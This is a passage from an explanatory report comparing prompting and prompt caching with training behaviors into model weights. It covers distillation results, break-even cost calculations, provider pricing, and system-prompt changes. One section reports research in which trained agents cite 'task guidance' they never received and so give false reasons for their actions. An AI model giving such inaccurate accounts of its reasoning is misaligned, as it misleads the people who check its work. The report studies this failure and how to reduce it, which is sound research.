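Developers can also train something that works like a prompt. The keys and values that a provider caches normally come from running the text of a prompt through the model. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) instead trained keys and values directly while keeping the model's weights fixed. Each layer gets a short series of these trained keys and values, which need not correspond to any actual text, and every later token attends to them as if they belonged to earlier text.

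On grade-school math problems, the trained prefix scored 44.8 percentage points higher than the best prompt made of worked examples and used 90% less computation. This comparison gives the prefix an advantage, because it had trained on many more examples than a prompt can hold. On difficult science questions, the prefix was about 11% more accurate than full fine-tuning, and its answers were 34% shorter. It did not improve results on competition math.

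For the shop, a prefix of 100 positions would take about 33 megabytes in the hypothetical model described earlier, compared with 1.3 gigabytes for the cached instructions. But Gupta and colleagues trained their prefixes to solve problems, so their results don't show that a prefix can hold a long list of policies. Common software for running models doesn't support trained prefixes directly. If it did, operators could avoid most of the cost of a long prompt and would have even less reason to change the weights.

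Other researchers are trying to make changes to weights nearly as quick as changes to prompts. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) notes that context distillation requires a separate training run for each new context, and replaces these runs with one learned mapping. *Internalizer* (2026) trains a system that turns a document into an adapter. The paper tests only whether a model can reconstruct the document from the adapter, and accuracy did not carry over to documents longer than those in training.

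*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports a test of writing a prompt into a small model's weights. The model answered 40.8% of grade-school math problems correctly without a prompt and 67.4% with 16 worked solutions and the phrase "Let's think step by step." After this prompt was written into its weights, it answered 59.1% correctly with no prompt, closing 69% of the gap. Adding the phrase again made almost no difference.

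### When the prompt comes back

However, restoring the prompt sometimes does harm. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained student models with on-policy distillation in 14 combinations of model and task, then tested them with and without the original prompt. In eight of the 14, the prompt lowered accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones. The table shows results for five of the combinations, in percent.

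| Task and student | Accuracy without the prompt | Accuracy with the prompt restored | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 |
| Medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-4B | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 |
| Math, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7 | 61.6 | 15.9 |

(Frozen Lake is a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes.)

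Before training, the Llama model in the first row scored 73.2% with the prompt. Training raised its score without the prompt but lowered its score with the prompt. This can happen because the loss compares the teacher only with the unprompted student. It does not constrain the student's behavior with the prompt, even though the student uses the same weights in both cases.

The last column exaggerates the problem for games and math. The models chose their tokens partly at random in those tasks, so an answer can change between attempts even with the same prompt. In the third row, about 47% of the wins would have become losses if the two sets of games had been unrelated. The fall in the win rate from 63.8% to 52.6% is better evidence for that row. This objection does not apply to the medical questions, because the models always chose the most probable token.

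The researchers reduced the damage by adding a second term to the loss, which penalizes the student when its prompted answers differ from its unprompted ones. In 12 of the 14 combinations, this lowered the share of correct answers that became wrong. The term can also weaken the effect of a prompt that is still useful. In the fourth row, the student's win rate with the prompt fell from 86.5% to 70.1%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures could change in a repeat run.

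If the shop trained its instructions into the model, keeping the old prompt as a backup might cause problems. The shop would have to test the trained model with and without the prompt, especially if some of its software still sent the instructions.

### References to instructions that are no longer there

A student can also copy the teacher's remarks about its prompt. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for simulated housework, online shopping and grid puzzles. The teacher completed tasks with a skill in its context, and the student trained on the successful attempts without the skill. In one attempt, the teacher explained that it needed to create a file "according to the task guidance." The student trained on that sentence and so learned to cite guidance it didn't have.

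Between 18% and 75% of the teacher's successful attempts contained such references, depending on the model and task. After training, they appeared in 12% to 46% of the students' test runs. On household tasks, telling the teacher not to mention the skill increased the share of its attempts with references that would lose their source, from 38.9% to 51.9%, partly because the teacher began to mention that instruction.

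Liu and colleagues then built a detector for these sentences and excluded them from the loss. This reduced the references by 73% to 95% without significantly lowering task success. For the smaller of their two models, the excluded sentences contained at most 1.2% of the training tokens. Excluding a similar number of random sentences did not help. Further training that rewarded successful attempts left the references at 69% or more of their original rate, since an agent can complete a task while giving a false reason for what it does.

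These references may do little harm to an agent's performance, but they mislead anyone who checks its reasoning. The shop's model might justify a decision by citing "the guidelines above" in a conversation that contains no guidelines.

### Knowledge that fits the training situation too closely

Some failures come from training on information that is useful only for a particular problem. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher the full solution to each math problem and trained the student without showing it the solution. All five models in the main experiment, which normally reason at length before answering, got worse at competition math. The largest drop was from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%.

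The teacher already had the answer, so it had little reason to reconsider a step or try another approach. The student learned to hesitate less too, even though it didn't have the answer. In a control experiment, a larger teacher raised the same student's score to 39.2% when the teacher lacked the solution, but lowered the score to 35.0% when the teacher had it. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) similarly found that reported gains from this kind of training did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. Standing instructions such as the shop's do not reveal the answer to each question, so these results are only limited evidence that training them into the weights would do similar harm.

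A more relevant danger is that trained knowledge may override the input. In *Prior-as-Skill* (2026), a model that reads images learned the usual order of a series of frames. Some trained versions got better at answering when the decisive frames were missing, and those that improved more also lost more accuracy when the frames contradicted the usual order. Similarly, a model trained on a shop's 30-day returns period might keep applying it after the shop puts a 60-day holiday policy in the prompt.

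### Copying a behavior instead of waiting for selection

Despite these failures, a developer can train much of a prompted behavior into a model without waiting for a better variant to appear by chance. Context distillation compares a student that lacks the prompt with a teacher that has it, so the teacher's good performance can't hide the student's weaknesses in the way that learning can hide poor genes. The loss is largest where the student and teacher differ most. Waddington similarly tested his flies without heat, but he could only select among them and had no way to correct them.

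Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat its successful attempts, is closer to selection. Liu and colleagues tested a model on household tasks, where it started at 39%. Reinforcement learning without a skill raised this to 92% in 5.7 hours. Copying the skilled behavior, with the false references excluded, raised it to 85% in 1.3 hours, and doing both raised it to 96% in 5.9 hours. SKILL0, which gradually removes the skill during reinforcement learning, reached 81% in 19.1 hours. Copying was therefore fast, but rewarding success could improve on it.

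Cheap prompting can even make it easier to copy a prompted behavior into weights. The teacher has to process the full prompt for thousands of training answers, and caching reduces the computation this takes. A good prompt also gives the student a better behavior to copy.

Successful prompting can also supply material for training instead of preventing it, and the two can alternate. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes an image generator whose prompts were written and revised by an agent using skills it had learned. The generator's average score across four benchmarks was 60.5 on its own and 81.8 with the agent. Training on the agent's prompts raised the generator's own score only to 65.1, about a fifth of the gain the agent had provided. But when the researchers deleted the agent's learned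 skills and attached it to the trained generator, the combination scored 82.3. The agent then learned new skills for the improved generator, and the score rose to 84.2.

Cheap prompting can therefore hide the reason to train a behavior into the weights, but the training methods remain available. If the shop's prompted model already answers well and its cached instructions cost $8 a day, neither customer complaints nor the bill gives the shop much reason to change the weights.

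## How many requests make training cheaper than prompting

Training the furniture shop's instructions into a model costs money upfront, so it saves money overall only if the shop handles enough requests afterward. The number of requests needed to recover the training cost is the break-even volume.

### The break-even formula

An operator that keeps a behavior in a prompt pays this much on each request:

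prompt cost = L × p × [h × r + (1 − h) × w]

L is the length of the prompt in tokens, and p is the ordinary price of a token. The cache hit rate, h, is the share of requests for which the prompt is already stored. Each prompt token costs r × p (the cache read price) in those requests and w × p (the cache write price) in the rest. Without caching, h is 0 and w is 1, so the prompt costs L × p per request.

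Training removes the prompt cost but can also change other costs:

saving per request = prompt cost + E − S

E is the value of the mistakes and delay that training avoids, and it is negative if the trained model makes more mistakes than the prompted one. S is any extra charge for running a custom model. Dividing the saving into the one-time cost gives the break-even volume:

break-even volume = F / saving per request

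F covers training, testing and any retraining. If the saving per request is zero or negative, training never pays, however many requests there are.

The same formula applies to other one-time investments that compete with training. *CPU-ARC* (Belcak, Heinrich et al., 2026) uses it for a system that turns a model's solution to one problem into a program for solving similar problems. Building the program costs 12 to 84 times as much as the original solution, and each use costs between 1/16 and 1/291 as much. A program would therefore pay for itself after about 12 to 90 uses, if it worked every time. The tests covered mathematical and scientific problems, but the shop could similarly use ordinary code to check whether a purchase is still within the returns period, and delete the instructions for that check from its prompt without changing any weights.

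An operator can also pay for a search that finds a better prompt. Running that search on a cheaper model saves money at first but may produce a prompt that costs more to use. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026) calculates the break-even volume, the number of requests at which the extra cost cancels the saving. Caching raised this volume in some cases and lowered it in others, because the discount saves more on whichever prompt has more input tokens. If the operator instead trains the whole prompt into the weights, only the untrained model still has a long prompt to cache, so a caching discount always raises the break-even volume for training.

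### A worked example

Suppose the shop pays $3 per million tokens for its 4,000 tokens of instructions, and training them into the model costs $6,000 in total. The table assumes that the trained model answers equally well and costs no more to run.

| Situation | Prompt cost per request | One-time cost | Break-even volume | Time at 10,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 1.2 cents | $6,000 | 500,000 | 50 days |
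| Every request reads the cache at a tenth of the price | 0.12 cents | $6,000 | 5 million | 500 days |
| The same, with training ten times cheaper | 0.12 cents | $600 | 500,000 | 50 days |

With caching, the shop takes ten times as long to recover the one-time cost of training, but a tenfold drop in that cost would cancel the effect. So cheap tokens weaken the financial case for training only if prompting gets cheaper faster than training does.

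Caching also breaks even at a much lower volume than training. Anthropic calculates that storing a prompt for five minutes pays off after one cache read, and storing it for an hour pays off after two. In this example, a developer who has never used caching can get 90% of the available saving almost immediately. Training would then save only the remaining 0.12 cents per request, which has to cover its full cost.

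### What training costs now

According to *Fine-Tuning Pricing*, Together AI, which rents out computing for AI models, bases a training bill on the number of tokens processed. It multiplies the tokens in the training data by the number of passes through them, then adds the tokens processed in evaluations during training.

The shop could train on 10,000 answers from its prompted model, which is one day's traffic. If each example had a 100-token question and a 200-token answer, three passes would use 9 million tokens. Three evaluations on another 1,000 examples would bring the total to 9.9 million.

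The next table applies current prices to this job. The prices for Inkling 2 Small come from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, which covers Tinker, the company's training service. The others come from Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models whose weights are public. The last column adds an illustrative $5,000 for staff to prepare the examples and test the result.

| Model | Cached instructions, per request | Training bill | Break-even volume, training bill only | Break-even volume with staff time |
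|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.12 cents | $322 | 270,000 | 4.4 million |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.104 cents | $144 | 140,000 | 4.9 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 0.0024 cents | $49 | 2.1 million | 210 million |
| Inkling 2 Small | 0.012 cents | $15 | 120,000 | 42 million |

Kimi K3 costs $3 per million uncached tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones, the same prices as in the worked example. The shop would break even in 27 days if it counted only the training bill, and in more than 14 months if it also counted staff time. On DeepSeek's model, where cached tokens cost 2% of the uncached price, breaking even would take more than 57 years.

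Training Inkling 2 Small costs about a twentieth as much as training Kimi K3, but the shop's total one-time cost falls by only 6%, from $5,322 to $5,015, because the shop still has to pay its staff. The prompt cost falls by 90%, so the break-even volume is more than nine times as high. Cheaper computing for training can offset cheaper prompting only until staff make up most of the one-time cost. If AI agents could prepare the examples and test the model cheaply, the staff cost might also fall.

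Caching also lowers the cost of training, but by much less than it lowers the cost of prompting. One pass of on-policy distillation through 10,000 answers on Kimi K3 would cost about $630 at Fireworks AI's ordinary rates and $280 with its discount for repeated text. The shop would save that $350 once, while caching saves it more than a cent on every prompted request.

Prices for training and prompting can also rise at different rates. In July 2026, Thinking Machines raised Tinker's prices by about 50% for running models but only about 10% for training them, according to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026). For an operator whose only one-time cost was training, that would have reduced the break-even volume by about 27%.

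### Changing one input at a time

The calculation depends on more than the shop's prices. Each row of the table changes one assumption in the worked example with full caching.

| Change | Saving per request | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 cents | 5 million |
| Only 90% of requests find the prompt in the cache | 0.26 cents | 2.3 million |
| Training avoids one $2 mistake per 1,000 requests | 0.32 cents | 1.9 million |
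| Training causes one extra $2 mistake per 1,000 requests | −0.08 cents | Never |
| The shop retrains every month for $500 | −0.05 cents | Never |
| Running the custom model costs 0.1 cents more per request | 0.02 cents | 30 million |

(The second row uses a write price of 1.25 times the ordinary one.)

The table omits daily request volume because it affects only how long the shop takes to break even. Reaching 5 million requests would take 137 years at 100 a day, but five days at a million a day. Two operators with identical prompts and prices can therefore reasonably make opposite choices.

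Hit rates matter more as cache reads get cheaper. On Claude Fable 5.2, a read costs only 2.5% of the ordinary price, so if one request in ten missed the cache, those misses would account for 85% of the prompt's cost. Lumer and colleagues warn that an agent can lose its cached prompt when its list of tools changes between requests. An operator whose prompt keeps changing this way would save more by training than one with a stable prompt, but it could usually get most of that saving by moving the changeable text to the end of the prompt.

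If training caused six more $2 mistakes per 10,000 requests, it would cancel the saving on cached instructions, so the training method matters. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, a system converted passages into adapters in a single step, and a model used the adapters to answer questions without seeing the passages. On the SQuAD reading test, its answers scored 46.3 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones. The same model scored 71.1 with the passage in its prompt and 15.1 with neither the passage nor the adapter. Part of the gap between the adapter and the prompt arose because the system had not trained on questions with formatting instructions. Still, an operator that needed accurate answers would lose far more from mistakes than it saved on tokens.

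That system also shows how training costs can shift from individual behaviors to shared infrastructure. Building it took 39,100 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models), or about $313,000 at $8 an hour. A single shop would not pay that to train one prompt into a model's weights, but a company serving hundreds of thousands of prompts might, if the answers became accurate enough.

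### Edited prompts and retired models

If the shop changes its returns policy, it can edit a prompt almost for free, but a trained model has to be retrained and tested again. In the worked example, training saves the shop $360 a month on cached instructions, so monthly retraining for $500 leaves it $140 worse off each month. Without caching, the instructions would cost $3,600 a month, and the shop would recover its $6,000 in about two months even with monthly retraining.

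The shop could train only the instructions that rarely change into the model and keep the returns policy in a prompt. It would retrain less often but save fewer tokens.

The provider may force the shop to train again even if the instructions never change. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as the models they came from. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, and its shutdown date is December 11, 2026, 491 days later. In the worked example, a shop with cached instructions and 10,000 requests a day needs 500 days to break even, so it would not recover its money before the shutdown even if it had finished training on the day of release.

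OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. If the notice came just after the shop finished training, the shop could handle about 1.8 million requests before the shutdown, far fewer than the 5 million it needs for training to cost less than prompting.

Prompts are much easier to move than trained changes. When OpenAI scheduled the November 30, 2026 shutdown of its tool for storing reusable prompts, it told customers to put the text in their own software. To move trained changes to a model with different weights, the shop would have to repeat the training, though it could reuse many of the questions and tests.

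Public weights give an operator more control, but a training service can still stop supporting a model. Thinking Machines retired 19 models on June 12, 2026, including six versions of Meta's Llama, and customers could no longer train or run them on the service. An operator with a copy of the weights could move to other machines but would have to arrange its own hosting.

### When running a custom model costs too much

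Providers can run an ordinary model cheaply because many customers share the same machines. A model that only the shop uses may need its own machines. Fireworks AI charges $8 an hour for an H100, a common GPU, or $192 a day. Prompting Kimi K3 would cost the shop about $45 a day: $12 for cached instructions, $3 for questions and $30 for answers. One H100 would cost more than four times as much, and large models need many GPUs.

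Even without caching, the shop's bill would be $153, still too low for training to save money at this volume. But rent stays fixed until an operator needs another machine, so the rent per request falls as traffic grows. If two H100s could handle 100,000 requests a day, they would cost $384, compared with $450 for the prompted model.

A company with many trained behaviors can also run several of them on one machine. According to documentation from Fireworks AI, one deployment can hold up to 100 adapters. In its newer price list, Fireworks also offers to run fine-tuned models on its shared machines, which could remove most of the extra charge.

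Even when specialized models share machines, each one normally needs its own keys and values for any text they all process, because those produced by one set of weights don't match another set. *PrefillShare* (2026) trains several specialized models to write their answers from keys and values computed by a single shared model. This reduced the memory for a session's prompt from 2 gibibytes to 0.5. The method requires extra training, but only once, and it saves memory in every later session.

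OpenAI's prices provide a real example in which training never becomes cheaper than prompting. OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers pay $25 per million tokens to train GPT-4.1, then $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens to run the trained model. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement for GPT-4.1. The table compares the shop's daily bill for a trained GPT-4.1 without the instructions to its bill for Luna with all 4,000 tokens of instructions.

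| Model | Instructions | Questions | Answers | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trained | $0 | $3.00 | $24.00 | $27.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna, cached prompt | $0.40 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna, uncached prompt | $4.00 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $5.10 |

The trained model would cost 18 times as much as Luna with a cached prompt, even if OpenAI charged nothing for the training. Luna may use more tokens to reason before it answers, but it would have to produce about 5,300 tokens for each answer to cost as much as GPT-4.1, which produces 200. The shop would still have to check that Luna followed its instructions well enough, but if it did, the shop would have no financial reason to keep the trained model.

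### Operators often cannot change the weights

An operator that would save money by training may not be able to do it. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and on July 2 it closed it to those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, eight days before GPT-4.1 shuts down. A customer that finished training on December 5 would have 40 days to use the trained model, enough for 400,000 of the shop's requests.

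Other companies still offer fine-tuning for some closed models. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers fine-tune several, including Amazon's own Nova models and Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. Tessl, a software company, reports that Google still offers fine-tuning for Gemini. Microsoft kept it available for GPT-4o after OpenAI withdrew it, and plans to run the resulting models until March 31, 2027. But a business that wants to train the strongest Claude or GPT model on its own instructions generally has to use an older closed model or an open one.

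The operator's decision then also depends on the difference in quality between the models. Suppose a trained open model costs 0.12 cents less per request than a prompted closed model but makes one more $2 mistake in every 1,000 requests. The extra mistakes cost 0.2 cents per request, so the operator loses 0.08 cents per request by switching, even if training is free. An operator in this position may keep prompting because it prefers the closed model, even if it would pay to train that model.

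### Why developers face a different calculation

A model developer can change the model's weights and spread the cost over all its users. Suppose a 50-token instruction appears in a billion requests a day, and the developer spends 2 cents on computing per million cached tokens. Processing the instruction costs $1,000 a day, so a $100,000 training project to replace it would pay for itself in 100 days. The shop would spend only 15 cents a day on the same instruction at Kimi K3's cache read price. If it could train the instruction into the weights for $6,000, it would need almost 110 years to break even.

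This advantage applies only to instructions that many operators share. If a developer trained one furniture shop's returns policy into its general model, other shops might get the wrong policy.

Developers also pay computing costs instead of list prices, and caching may reduce those costs by more than the discounts suggest. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reproduce much of the effect of worked examples without including them in every prompt. The researchers measured how the examples changed each part of the model's attention, averaged the changes over several questions and applied the averages to later ones. The method involves the same choice between a one-time cost and a repeated one as training does, although it is not a form of training.

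Each question took 29,350 billion arithmetic operations with the examples in the prompt and 3,180 billion without them, so Xiong and colleagues' method made up for its one-time computation after about 36 questions. With the examples cached, a question took only 3,340 billion operations, which reduced the saving by more than 99% and raised the break-even point to about 5,900 questions. For a developer that considered only this computation, caching would weaken the reason to train even more than a 90% price discount does for an operator. But the count excludes the memory needed to store cached text, and there are no public figures for what the leading laboratories pay to serve a cached token.

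High demand can still justify more training, especially when the training reduces costs that caching doesn't. Training a small model for longer, for instance, improves its performance without making it more expensive to run. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) gives the example of Qwen2-0.5B, whose developer trained it on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the amount that would make the best use of a fixed training budget if running the model were free.

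Developers can also save money by training models to write shorter answers, because prompt caching lowers the cost of input but not output. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a team at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, trained a model on concise answers to questions about images. The model used about 30 tokens per answer, while Qwen3.5-4B, a model of similar size, used 1,284. The concise model needed one thirty-fifth as much computation per correct answer and was nearly as accurate (69.1% compared with 70.4%). This shows how much computation shorter answers can save, even when the length of the input makes little difference. However, the team did not test whether an instruction to be brief would have worked equally well, so the result does not measure the benefit of training the behavior instead of prompting for it.

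### One price cut, two effects

Whether a developer keeps the savings from training depends on how it charges. In a chat app with a fixed monthly subscription, the developer pays for processing its own system prompt and keeps any money it saves by shortening the prompt. If operators pay by the token, a shorter prompt reduces the developer's revenue as well as its costs. The developer may still train the behavior into the model to attract customers or to free machines for other requests.

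Suppose a developer charges $0.30 per million cached tokens and spends $0.05 to process them. The shop's instructions bring in 0.12 cents per request and cost the developer 0.02 cents, leaving a profit of 0.10 cents. If the developer cuts the price to $0.10, the shop's break-even volume triples from 5 million to 15 million requests, so the shop has less reason to train. The developer's computing cost stays the same, so its profit on the instructions falls to 0.02 cents per request. It would therefore lose less profit if the instructions became unnecessary, which gives it less financial reason to keep the shop dependent on a long prompt.

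If all computing became half as expensive, a developer whose one-time cost was entirely computing would break even after the same number of requests. If the developer passed the full reduction on to the shop, the shop's prompt cost would halve, but most of its $6,000 one-time cost would still go to staff. If computing made up $322 of that $6,000, the amount of Kimi K3's training bill, the shop's break-even volume would rise from 5 million to about 9.7 million requests.

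Lower prices may also bring a developer more traffic and help it reach its break-even volume sooner. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion a month a year later, according to figures from its chief executive that the DatologyAI team cites. Prices were only one possible cause of this growth, and some of it came from longer answers rather than more requests. The shop gets no comparable benefit, because cheaper tokens don't make more people ask about furniture.

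## What developers keep in prompts and what they train

Few companies have publicly explained why they leave behaviors in prompts. Those that have done so mention price, but they usually put more weight on how quickly they can change a prompt and how well new models follow one, which suggests that cheap tokens are not the main reason.

### An agent company that chose prompts

Manus makes an AI agent for tasks that take many steps, such as reviewing a batch of résumés. At the start, the company chose to write prompts for the best models that other companies offered instead of training its own from open-source ones. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, gives two reasons. Manus could release improvements in hours instead of weeks, and it could move to a better model whenever one appeared. At an earlier startup, Ji had trained models to search text and extract information from it,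 and the arrival of GPT-3 and Flan-T5 made them irrelevant overnight.

Price influenced how Manus wrote its prompts more than whether it used them. Ji considers the share of input that comes from the cache to be the most important measure for a working agent. Manus's agents read about 100 tokens for each one they write, so at the Claude Sonnet prices Ji quotes, the input for a million tokens of output would cost $300 uncached and $30 fully cached. Manus therefore keeps the opening of its prompt fixed and leaves every tool's description in place, even when it temporarily blocks the agent from using that tool.

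Training could not have replaced most of this input, because a typical task takes about 50 tool calls and the agent has to read the result of each one.

Manus also uses the context to make its agent more reliable. An agent can lose track of its goal over 50 steps, so Manus's agent keeps rewriting a to-do list, which puts the goal back near the end of its context. Another company might have trained the model to stay on task instead. The agent has to write the lists as output, which caching doesn't discount, so they are not especially cheap.

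Speed and the freedom to change models best explain Manus's choice. Both reasons would have held even if tokens had cost ten times as much, since each round of training would still have taken weeks. But a young company may also have lacked the data, staff and computing power to train a competitive agent. ZenML's *Context Engineering for Production AI Agents at Scale* summarizes a later talk by Manus and also describes a deliberate decision to avoid early fine-tuning, but this account too comes from the company.

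### Lines that disappeared from Claude's system prompt

Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps. When an instruction disappears from a new model's prompt, Anthropic may have trained the behavior into the weights.

Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, found that Claude 3.7's prompt contained several "hot-fixes", short instructions aimed at particular mistakes, such as one to count letters step by step. Claude 4's prompt contained none of them, yet the model could still count the Rs in "strawberry". Breunig concluded that Anthropic first corrects a problem in the prompt and then trains the correction into the next model.

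One correct answer is weak evidence for this. A more capable model might count letters correctly without any training aimed at that mistake, and by 2025 the strawberry question was so well known that the answer could have appeared in ordinary training text.

The table lists more cases from later prompts. Its sources are Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) and two comparisons of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1: Willison's *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) and Breunig's *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026).

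| Instruction | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Donald Trump is the current US president | In Opus 4.6's prompt, gone from Opus 4.7's |
| Avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" | In Opus 4.6's prompt, gone from Opus 4.7's, added to Fable 5.1's |
| Give an abusive user one warning before ending the conversation | In Fable 5's prompt, gone from Fable 5.1's |
| Never encourage a user to keep talking to Claude | In Fable 5's prompt, gone from Fable 5.1's |
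| Use one search for a single fact and five to ten for deeper research | In Fable 5's prompt, replaced in Fable 5.1's by advice to use as many as needed |

The line about the president is the clearest case of training making part of a prompt unnecessary. Without that line, Opus 4.6 tended to deny that Trump was president, because its training data was too old. Opus 4.7, which has reliable knowledge up to January 2026, learned the fact from newer training text, so nobody had to decide that the line was worth training in. The ease of prompting can't prevent this kind of learning, which happens as a by-product of training a new model.

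Willison presumes that Anthropic dropped the ban on "honestly" because Opus 4.7 no longer overused the word. A later edition of the prompt, dated November 9 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), gives this some support. It shares a passage about rude users with Fable 5.1's prompt but omits the ban, so Anthropic was still editing the older model's prompt after adding the ban to Fable 5.1's. Anthropic may have seen no need for the ban in Opus 4.7, or it may have paid less attention to an older model's style.

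Breunig suggests that either the habit was hard to train out of Fable 5.1 or Anthropic noticed it too late. In either case, removing an instruction for one model did not mean the next could do without it. Unlike a gene that has spread through a whole population, a trained behavior may not carry over to the next generation, so a developer has to check each new model for it and may have to prompt for it again.

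The rule about abusive users seems to have moved to another part of the prompt. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about ending conversations, it described a detailed procedure and attributed it to a block of instructions outside the published prompt. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, the one it uses in some chats with web search off. An instruction can therefore be removed from the published prompt while the model still receives it.

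Anthropic may also remove an instruction because it no longer wants the behavior. Breunig speculates that the rule against encouraging users to keep talking caused abrupt endings or reduced use of the product. Anthropic may have removed the search limits because newer models followed the exact numbers too literally, or because it had trained the model extensively on searching.

Anyone with access to the models could test these explanations. Anthropic's updates to the apps' system prompts do not apply to its API, the service through which other software sends requests to Claude. A researcher could use the API to send an old and a new model the same questions with no system prompt, and count how often each behaved as a dropped instruction had required. A higher count for the new model would show that its weights produce the behavior more often, though not that Anthropic had trained for this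 on purpose. Breunig's strawberry test was of this kind, but it used only one question and did not include the old model.

### What Anthropic added to its prompts

Speed better explains many of the instructions Anthropic has added. Fable 5.1's prompt has a long new section against reproducing song lyrics. The section appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on lyrics, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence.

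Some information changes too often to train into an existing model. On October 30, the prompt for Opus 4.7 listed Fable 5.1 among Anthropic's newest models, and on November 9 it listed Fable 5.2. Opus 4.7 came out in April, and Anthropic probably wouldn't retrain it for every product launch, even if prompting were expensive.

OpenAI also uses prompts to correct its models' odd habits. According to Willison, it instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming agent, not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant.

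Prompting and training can also work together. Fable 5.1's prompt has a new line telling Claude never to agree that self-harm helps someone. Breunig assumes that Anthropic already trains its models on such cases and added the line in case the model's tendency to please users overrode that training. Removing the line would save about 30 tokens per conversation, which is trivial compared with the harm from a single bad answer.

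As at Manus, price more visibly affects the layout of these prompts than their content. Anthropic puts the current date and time a few lines from the end of Fable 5.1's prompt, which Willison points out makes sense for caching.

### Shorter prompts for newer models

Anthropic has removed far more from the prompt for Claude Code than from the one for its chat apps. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) found that Claude Code's prompt shrank only from 188 lines to 169 with the launch of Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Anthropic later cut it by 80% for the Fable 5 models.

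Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, attributed this cut to how the new models respond to examples, which tended to limit them to the approaches shown when they could have come up with better ones. Anthropic had earlier used short prompts full of examples and restrictions for its first models, then longer prompts as models got better at understanding them.

Shihipar's explanation is about the quality of the results, but cost could have contributed, since Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.5. The cut also doesn't show that Anthropic trained the deleted instructions into the weights. A more capable model may work out what a user wants without having trained on those particular instructions, just as a more experienced person needs less guidance on an unfamiliar job.

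Operators have had to shorten their prompts too. According to Breunig, Anthropic advises customers to simplify their skills considerably for the new models or remove them. The writer Mike Taylor got terrible slide presentations from Fable with an existing skill, then much better ones after deleting much of the skill's instructions. An operator that moves a prompt to a new model may have to rewrite it, though deleting a few paragraphs is much faster than training.

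### OpenAI's reasons for closing fine-tuning

The most direct support for the hiding hypothesis comes from OpenAI. It opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and reported the following year that thousands of organizations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. In 2025 it was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses, comparing it to having a suit tailored.

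When OpenAI began closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in May 2026, it emailed developers that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". It also said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. Sawers (2026) quotes the email in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, and NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* gives the same wording.

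OpenAI, a provider, is saying here that cheap prompting has reduced the demand for training. But it named cost, speed and reliability together and gave no figures to separate their effects. It may have used "cheaper" to mean that customers avoid the work of preparing examples and testing a trained model, which would be true even if token prices had not changed.

OpenAI may also have reduced demand for fine-tuning by limiting which models customers could train. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, one developer pointed out that customers could train only GPT-4.1 models on example answers and only o4-mini with reinforcement learning. A customer who wanted GPT-5.5's abilities could prompt it but not fine-tune it. Some customers may have given up fine-tuning because the models they could train were old, rather than because prompting was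 cheap.

Another commenter in the thread blamed a shortage of computing power and complained that OpenAI's prices for new models had risen steeply in 2026. These are customers' guesses, but they are consistent with OpenAI preferring to use its chips for its newest models.

On June 3, less than a month after it first restricted fine-tuning, OpenAI also announced that it was ending Agent Builder, its evaluation dashboard and its tool for storing reusable prompts. Since it closed a prompting tool as well as the fine-tuning service, OpenAI may have been simplifying its whole developer platform.

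### Who still trains

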